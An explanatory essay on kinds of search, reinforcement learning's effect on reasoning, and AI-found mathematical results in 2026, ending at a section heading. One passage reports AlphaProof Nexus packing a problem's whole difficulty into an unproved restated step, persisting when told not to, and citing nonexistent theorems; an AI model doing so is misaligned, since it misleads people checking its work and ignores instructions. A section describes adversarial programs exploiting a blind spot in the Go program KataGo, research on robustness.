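People use the phrase "brute force" for at least four procedures, including trying every arrangement of dominoes. These procedures rely on judgment to very different degrees.

### What people mean by brute force

Exhaustive search, the strict kind of brute force, checks every candidate in a defined space. It can't miss an answer in that space, and it works without any information about where the answer might be. But the number of candidates can be very large. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six turns ahead, three for each side, means examining 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion.

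Guided search uses a learned or hand-written rule to choose which candidates to try first and which to skip. If a program keeps only the three most promising moves at each of six turns, 3⁶ = 729 lines remain. But the search can discard the right answer. If it keeps the best move 95 percent of the time at each turn, the chance that the best line survives all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent.

Some lines are safe to skip. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that another move loses the queen to one reply. White can reject the second move without looking at Black's other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it always leads to the same choice as examining every line.

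| How a program looks six turns ahead | Lines examined | Can it miss the best line? |
|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 1,838,265,625 | No |
| Alpha-beta pruning, at its most efficient | 85,749 | No |
| Three most promising moves each turn | 729 | Yes |

Even the program that examines every line needs some judgment. Few games end within six turns, so it has to estimate which player has the better position at the end of each line.

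Repeated sampling means asking a model for many independent attempts at one problem and keeping any that pass a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.001, that chance is 63 percent for 1,000 attempts and 99.3 percent for 5,000.

Repeated attempts help only if *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is greater than zero and a verifier can recognize a success. Without a reliable verifier, more attempts can make the results worse. If a verifier accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, then 1,000 attempts at *p* = 0.001 will produce, on average, one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass.

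The other condition is easy to meet in principle. Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) point out that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce correct reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts. Finding one particular 100-token solution this way, with 100,000 tokens to choose from at each step, would take about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. A model that needs only 1,000 attempts is far from searching blindly, because what it learned in training lets it avoid almost all of that search.

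A team of agents is a group of models that run code, divide up a problem and pass results to one another. Their attempts are not independent, so the formula doesn't apply. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model finds each step in one attempt out of ten. If it has to write the whole proof at once, it succeeds about once in 10 billion attempts. If a verifier checks each step and the agents build on the steps that pass, they need about 100 attempts. This makes the search 100 million times shorter without making the models better at any single step.

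Mathematicians can seem to disagree about an AI result when they have different kinds of search in mind. In July 2026 a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Andrew Blumberg was unsurprised, because he expects AI to find short counterexamples that people have missed only because searching is tedious. In *Brute intelligence*, the blogger benn quotes both and suggests the term "brute intelligence" for a method between blind search and human insight, in which a system makes a huge number of educated guesses and uses each round of tests to inform the next. Tao and Blumberg can both be right if Tao meant blind search and Blumberg meant guided search.

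### A direct comparison of exhaustive and guided search

LeGris and colleagues rebuilt people's wrong answers to grid puzzles as programs. Trying every one-line change to the correct programs, 16 million changes in all, reproduced 25.8 percent of the errors. Their language model's proposals reproduced about twice as many. With only 15 proposals per wrong answer, the model also found 89 percent of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

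The comparison is not quite even, because the model could change several lines at once. But extending the exhaustive search to do the same would take a lot more computation. Sixteen million changes across 400 puzzles is about 40,000 per puzzle, so trying every pair of changes would mean testing roughly 800 million programs per puzzle.

The model could narrow tens of thousands of possibilities to 15, but it couldn't reliably pick the right one, so its proposals still had to be checked. It missed 11 percent of the programs that the exhaustive search found, and many of its proposals failed when the researchers ran them.

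### Chess

Even IBM's Deep Blue, the standard example of brute force, couldn't rely on exhaustive search when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, enough to get through 1.8 billion lines in around nine seconds. Looking two turns further would have taken more than three hours, far longer than a player has for a move. Deep Blue's knowledge of chess was largely in the rules people wrote for scoring positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) groups it with Stockfish, a modern program that also descends from alpha-beta search.

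AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and its search spends most of its time on the moves the network rates highly. In results published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6, with the rest drawn. The network's estimates evidently made up for much of the difference in search.

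In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers built a chess network that rates the available moves without searching ahead. The network, which has 270 million adjustable values, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) gives an average rating there of 1525 and puts only 10 percent of players above 2000. But the network had learned from evaluations that another program, Stockfish, produced by searching. AlphaZero's evaluations also came partly from search, because its network learned from the moves its search had ranked highly.

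Learned judgment can also catch what a deep search misses. In chess, a fortress is a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, built a fortress from a losing position and drew. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99 percent chance of winning.

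Searching a few moves deeper doesn't help in a fortress, because the stronger side is still ahead at the end of every line. A person can see that no piece can get through, however many moves are played. Leela was also searching, so the game doesn't show what its network could do alone. One game is also weak evidence of overall strength. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list of chess programs. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, so the best programs now combine large searches with learned judgment.

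### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attacking programs that beat it more than 97 percent of the time. The attackers won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing good Go. In the best-known attack, they let KataGo's stones form a ring and then surrounded it, and KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

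KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games. The developer added more positions, but another attacker, which used a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version. KataGo was allowed 65,536 visits (search steps) per move in those games. More search lowered the attackers' success rates but did not remove the weakness.

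Guided search depends on the judgment that guides it, so it can miss moves that this judgment undervalues. If KataGo's network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that would capture it. An exhaustive search would consider those moves, but it could never look far enough ahead in Go.

KataGo's training on earlier rings of stones did not reliably carry over to new ones, which suggests that it had learned something narrower about capture than the rule a person would learn. A competent player who loses a ring can work out why and will recognize a bigger ring next time. KataGo's losses alone would be weaker evidence, because the attackers trained against a fixed opponent for a huge number of games. No one has done that to a human player, and people might have exploitable blind spots too.

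### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Language models get much of their guidance from reinforcement learning (RL). When developers use RL for mathematics, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a verifier marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already occasionally solve.

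They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why *k* matters:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model eight times as accurate on a single attempt, yet it can no longer solve problem B at all.

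Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when they had one or a few attempts, but the base models (the same models before RL) caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the model solved after RL. They concluded that RL made models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason.

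The arithmetic of the training helps explain this. A common method called GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the average mark for that problem from the attempt's mark and dividing by the standard deviation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per problem will fail all eight 99.2 percent of the time. Self-play in chess or Go is different because one side wins every decisive game, so even very weak players have successes to learn from.

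One reply to Yue and colleagues is that base models catch up partly through luck. Every answer in the AIME, the high-school contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,000 independent blind guesses per problem, a guesser would find the right answer to about 63 percent of the problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By that measure, a model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

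This weakens the evidence from mathematics, but luck can't explain all of it. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. Wen and colleagues relied mainly on another language model to judge the reasoning, though they checked some of its judgments by hand.

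### Evidence from 2026

Much of the newer evidence supports the view that RL mostly makes existing successes more common. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models with the models they had been before RL, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- finishing an answer before reaching the length limit
- being right more often when the model does finish
- solving problems that the earlier model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

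On physics problems, the first part added 1.7 points on average, the second 2.6 and the third only 0.3. The third part never added more than 2.1 points for any model on any of Yang's four sets of physics and mathematics problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The earlier version solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

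RL may also change little of what a model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent with RL. They had the base model write the solutions but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens this way recovered 90.5 percent of the gain.

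A few tokens can matter so much because each one affects everything the model writes afterward. The mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed points, its accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. The useful skill was apparently stopping to check at the right time.

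*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared rewarding small models for answers they already rated likely with rewarding them for correct answers. The first method produced only limited gains. RL needs the verifier because the answer a model rates most likely is often wrong. The earlier results therefore don't mean that RL merely makes a model's likely answers likelier.

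The best evidence that RL can create something new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on an invented language, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The language's rules replace groups of letters with single letters. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on harder problems.

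Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 test problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. The researchers compare this to how chess experts learn to see several pieces as one familiar pattern.

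Training the model only on its successful attempts worked less well, because those attempts contained invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm, and the model copied them. RL also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

The length limit makes this result less impressive. The problems were hard because the model ran out of room, and with more room it might have solved them one step at a time. Yang's method would not count such problems as newly solvable. But the shortcuts were new, valid and reusable, and people also combine steps to make long problems manageable.

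Other studies suggest that RL depends on what a model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that a model that had learned two operations separately could learn through RL to apply one after the other, and could then handle longer chains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, RL improved performance on chains of three to five parts only if the model had already seen two-part examples. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

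A little outside help can give a model the starting point it lacks. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, had a teacher work through 20 of them, and then continued RL. On average, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RL left it slightly lower.

On balance, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues for ordinary RL on short problems. But the difference between being more reliable and solving new problems shrinks as problems get longer. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises that to 99 percent per step, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, even though it may have learned no new kind of step.

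None of these studies tested a leading model, so they can't show how much RL contributed to the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026. The largest models in Yang's comparison and in the study by Yue and colleagues had 32 billion parameters.

### Which guidance counts as understanding?

A judgment can shorten a search without amounting to understanding. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin every solution with the word "Alright", its accuracy rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, an increase about a third as large as the gain from reinforcement learning. The model needs fewer attempts with this word, but the word has nothing to do with the mathematics. It may simply steer the model toward text in which people work carefully.

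The guidance behind a search counts as understanding when it depends on a reason that also applies to new cases. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a small example when they repeated their experiment with a language model that simplified logical expressions. After RL, the model could reduce "X, or exactly one of Y and Y" to X, which is valid because "exactly one of Y and Y" can never be true. It applied this rule correctly in 7 of 9 test problems, although no one had shown it the rule and its training had never required it. KataGo's judgment about rings of stones guides a far more impressive search, but it doesn't depend on a reason that carries over to new cases.

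People may also be able to learn the idea behind a program's guidance. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts missing from human games, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. There were only four players, and practice might explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that part of AlphaZero's judgment consisted of general ideas that strong players could use.

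AlphaZero could use those ideas in new positions, which is one part of conceptual understanding, but it could not explain why they work, and the researchers had to extract them from its network. This inability matters little in chess, where a good move wins whether or not anyone can explain it, but much more in mathematics, where people want to learn from a proof why a theorem is true.

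## How did AI systems find their mathematical results of 2026?

A correct proof could come from one good idea or from a lucky guess after thousands of failures. To tell which, we need to know how many attempts the system made, where the decisive idea came from, and whether experts found the method new. The number of attempts often goes unreported. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

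### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbors one unit away and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a large grid with spacing 1, a point has 24 others at distance √325, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways: 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15². If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, we get about 12*n* pairs at distance 1. With well-chosen larger numbers in place of 325, the count grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

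On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and moved to number systems of higher and higher degree, where writing down one element takes more and more ordinary numbers. In these systems each of the chosen primes splits into more factors, which gives more ways to make differences of length 1. A construction by Golod and Shafarevich, well known to number theorists, supplies systems in which this gain outweighs the losses.

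Nine mathematicians checked the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) say that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", after which people improved the writing with the help of OpenAI's Codex. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read the model's reasoning trace and found that within this one run the model went quickly through a vast array of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical when it reached the one that worked. The trace includes the suggestion that high degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

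OpenAI says it had not trained the model specially for mathematics or given it software for searching through proof strategies. However, it ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement does not give the number the model failed to solve.

The nine mathematicians disagreed about how large a leap the proof was. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős problems, was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample that generalized Erdős's own grid. Finding it would have required a mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory. Few people would have met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one, but nobody had a reason to bring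 them together.

Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure the leap. He defines the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2ᵏ + *t*, where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and *t* is the time the expert would then need. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hint could try every hint of that length, which for 10 bits means 1,024 attempts.

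To find the unit distance result, an expert would first have needed a hint to look for a counterexample. That hint is only one bit of information, but it is worth more than most because so few people expected a counterexample to exist. Another generic hint would lead the expert to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the full list of hints is fairly short, and that experts would have needed many more to find Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem, the number of different distances among *n* points, though he calls this speculation. He also says he would have recommended the unit distance paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

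Sawin explains that the third hint is hard to think of because the natural generalization is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system. That gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

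Neglect is only part of the explanation, because Tsimerman was looking in nearly the right place and still missed the construction. Shankar thinks the model had an original and ingenious idea, which is compatible with Bloom's view that the model combined unusual patience with a wide knowledge of existing tools.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind also published its failures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the AlphaProof Nexus system on 353 Erdős problems that already had statements in Lean. It solved 9 (about 2.5 percent), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

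The system works in episodes, in which a language model edits a partial proof, receives Lean's error messages and tries again. The researchers stopped work on a problem after 3,000 unsuccessful episodes. In the full version, many copies of the model share a database of partial proofs, and other models rank the proofs by how promising they are. An older program, AlphaProof, tries to fill small gaps.

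A much simpler version of this elaborate search later solved all nine problems too. Its copies worked separately, using only the language model, Lean's feedback and notes from their own earlier episodes. It cost more on the harder problems, so the shared database and rankings made the search cheaper, but they weren't necessary to solve any of the nine. The researchers tested the simple version only on problems that the full version had solved, so it might do worse on others.

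The proof for Problem 125 shows the kind of idea the system found. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, as N grows. The answer is no, and the proof uses powers of 3 and 4 that are close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Sums of these smaller members reach at most 206, and any other sum is at least 243, so the numbers from 207 to 242 are missing. The proof combines gaps like this at many scales to show that the share gets as close to zero as we like for some values of N.

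The question had been open since 1996. Comparing powers of different numbers is a standard technique. Most of the other eight proofs also used familiar tools, although Tsoukalas and colleagues describe some of the combinations as sophisticated.

In its failed attempts at a sample of unsolved problems, the system often put the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so when told not to. In other cases it relied on supposedly published theorems that did not exist. Lean prevented these attempts from counting as proofs, but it could not supply the missing idea.

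### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves points using formulas built from addition and multiplication. For example, one map moves (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and we can undo it by subtracting x². The Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can always undo it.

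In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to him. If we write *u* for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

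- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check this in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked it with Isabelle, a computer proof assistant.

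Finding the map is much harder than checking it. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao explains why brute force was unlikely to succeed. The formulas have degree 7, so the determinant could have degree 18, and a degree-18 polynomial in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. All of them except the constant must be zero, which makes 1,329 conditions (Tao gives 1,299). A general formula of degree 7 has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three coordinates. Even if each coefficient could only be a whole number from −10 to 10, there would be about 10⁴⁷⁶ maps to try.

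The calculation rules out exhaustive search, but a search that starts from a well-chosen structure would have far fewer candidates. Mathematicians soon found such a structure in the counterexample. We can write (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket we choose as the linear factor. Three different pairs of factors therefore have the same product. But if we fix the scale of the factors and require that they share no root, a small change can't swap roots between them, so different pairs that are close together have different products.

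Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The pairs must still be restricted to a set that polynomial formulas can match exactly with ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one restriction works, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

People worked out this account afterward, so it does not show that Fable found the map this way. Neither Tao's post nor Anthropic's later comments give the number of attempts. Mathew told Fortune magazine that anyone can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The evidence rules out blind search but does not show how much insight guided the successful search.

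### Zeros of the zeta function

The public record is much better for a result from August. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a particular line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised that proven minimum to 67.2 percent.

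Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on separate tasks. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Anthropic divides the subagents by what they did:

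| Role | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Developed the key mathematical ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the first version of the paper | 2 |

After that, Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These messages contained no mathematics, but without them Claude might have stopped after its first 650 ideas. Anthropic says Claude was initially skeptical that it could make progress.

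Claude reached the result by combining two existing lines of work. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying how zeros are distributed along the line. Using these methods required assuming the Riemann hypothesis, but four mathematicians (Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh) recently showed how to use them without that assumption. The second is a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

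Claude's argument associates zeros on the line with positive quantities and zeros off the line with negative ones. It then uses an inequality to get from totals over all the zeros to a count of the positive quantities. For a simple example, suppose that some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20. Without finding any of the numbers, we can show that at least five are positive, however many negative ones there are. The negative numbers only lower the total, so the positive ones must add up to at least 10. If there were four or fewer positive numbers, their squares would add up to at least 4 × 2.5² = 25, which is more than 20.

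Anthropic says the decisive step was the "courage" to treat the positive and negative parts together, and some of the calculation would not surprise a specialist. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one (Howlett, in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*). Both descriptions can be right, because seeing how to join two lines of work can be a new idea.

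Claude failed 650 times, which is a tiny number for a search with no fixed list of candidates, so it must have had good judgment about what to try. It also explored its ideas much more deeply in the second session, so its success did not come simply from trying one more idea. We can't say whether a person would have needed fewer attempts, because mathematicians rarely count the ideas they abandon.

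Claude also chose the question. Sumner had asked about the full hypothesis, and Claude found the weaker result along the way. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees this as evidence that AI can do interesting research in addition to solving the problems people give it. Before the paper came out, subagents proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the proof, and another employee worked with Claude to produce a version in Lean.

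### Does AI only find counterexamples and recombine known methods?

Later in August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI's advances in mathematics were generally of two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others applied known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them. According to the essay, AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, although it might soon.

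Famous results are a biased sample, so *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT model on 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. The unsolved ones went to stronger versions of the model in a second and third round. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another run of the same model accepted 84 percent of these, but no experts checked them.

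The counterexamples were mostly unoriginal. In the first two rounds, the reviewing model classed about 60 percent of the accepted counterexamples as ones any specialist would try, and the rest as standard constructions. Some exploited a carelessly stated problem, for instance by offering a graph with a single point. In the third round, which had the strongest model and the hardest problems, the counterexamples were usually less routine, and proofs outnumbered them 11 to 6. The models typically used 25,000 to 35,000 output tokens per attempt, about a thousandth of what Claude used on the zeta function, so the study shows what models can achieve with relatively little computation.

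Some of OpenAI's ten results from early August were already proofs, so the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples has not held up. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* mentions one proof about games for two players who share quantum entanglement. The proof shows that if the players can't always win a game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls toward zero as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) he writes that these results affected him in a way that earlier announcements had not.

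More proofs followed in the autumn, including one of the Komlós conjecture. According to this conjecture, given any number of arrows no longer than 1, we can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed limit. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, credits a "flurry of AI developments" with the solution. In November an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't be vastly better than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a human attempt at a proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong.

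A proof can still recombine known methods. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes a system in which some copies of an Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, and others proposed new ones, combined them, tested them or supervised the work.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October, is a better test of the claim about recombination. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, such as "x is 3 more than y", so that choosing one value fixes the other. We can easily check whether all the rules can hold at once by picking a value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that it is extremely hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles in which almost none can.

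Proofs of this kind often need a code, a way of writing down values so that a quick test can detect cheating. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years and knew the usual codes. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes texts in which she says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" that is neither the long code nor the short code, two standard types.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reported that experts were working hard on the problem, and that three of them rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumors of an AI proof spread. Neglect therefore does not explain this result, though it partly explains the unit distance disproof. Still, Moshkovitz gave her opinion on the night of the release, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also suspects there may be a proof using a more natural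 code.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 groups of results in the same October release from OpenAI, supports her view of the code. Xie rated the Unique Games code as new, meaning that a search found no precedent for it, although its parts are classical. Much of the rest of the proof relies on a theorem that people had already proved.

The AI proofs in the survey often applied an established method in a new setting. One proof, for example, used a 1983 theorem about a special kind of map to show that a much-studied object called Thompson's group F lacks a property called amenability. Xie found several other techniques that seemed new, but no foundational theory comparable to the largest human ones. These ratings are provisional because an AI model read the proofs and compared them with earlier work, and some of its literature searches were incomplete.

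Xie also reports that one of the new devices, a lemma from an AI proof about three-layer logic circuits, has since helped establish a similar limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. The lemma worked on a problem it was not made for, which is the kind of evidence we would want of a new concept, but the example is modest because the second problem extends the first.

The proofs have also become much longer. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in May that models could then produce proofs of three or four pages at most. Some of the October manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. A long proof need not contain a deep idea, but experts are less likely to have missed it only because they never looked for it.

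Missing citations in AI papers make it harder to separate invention from recombination. Wood notes that the unit distance paper did not properly cite closely related work, although the model was in some sense familiar with it. Jenne and colleagues describe a separate test in which experts judged that several AI solutions credited their sources so poorly that they would count as plagiarism if a person had written them. There has also been a dispute over credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which shows that solutions to the standard equations of fluid motion can break down.

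The October results weaken the essay's claim. If recombination includes building an unfamiliar code from classical parts, much of human mathematics is recombination too. The claim about large new frameworks is stronger. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model was not "building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting conjectures. But very few mathematicians have founded a new branch either, and those who did usually needed years.

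## What does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show about machine reasoning?

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* (the natural logarithm of *x*) is prime. Adding up these fractions gives an estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. For a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. For a billion, the difference is about 1,700. The hypothesis implies that the difference never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 for a million and about 31,600 for a billion.

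The zeta function matters because each of its non-trivial zeros adds a ripple to the distribution of the primes. A zero on the line that Riemann identified adds a ripple that grows like √*x*. A zero to the right of the line would add one that grows faster, so the primes would sometimes deviate much further from the estimate.

### The release and the checks

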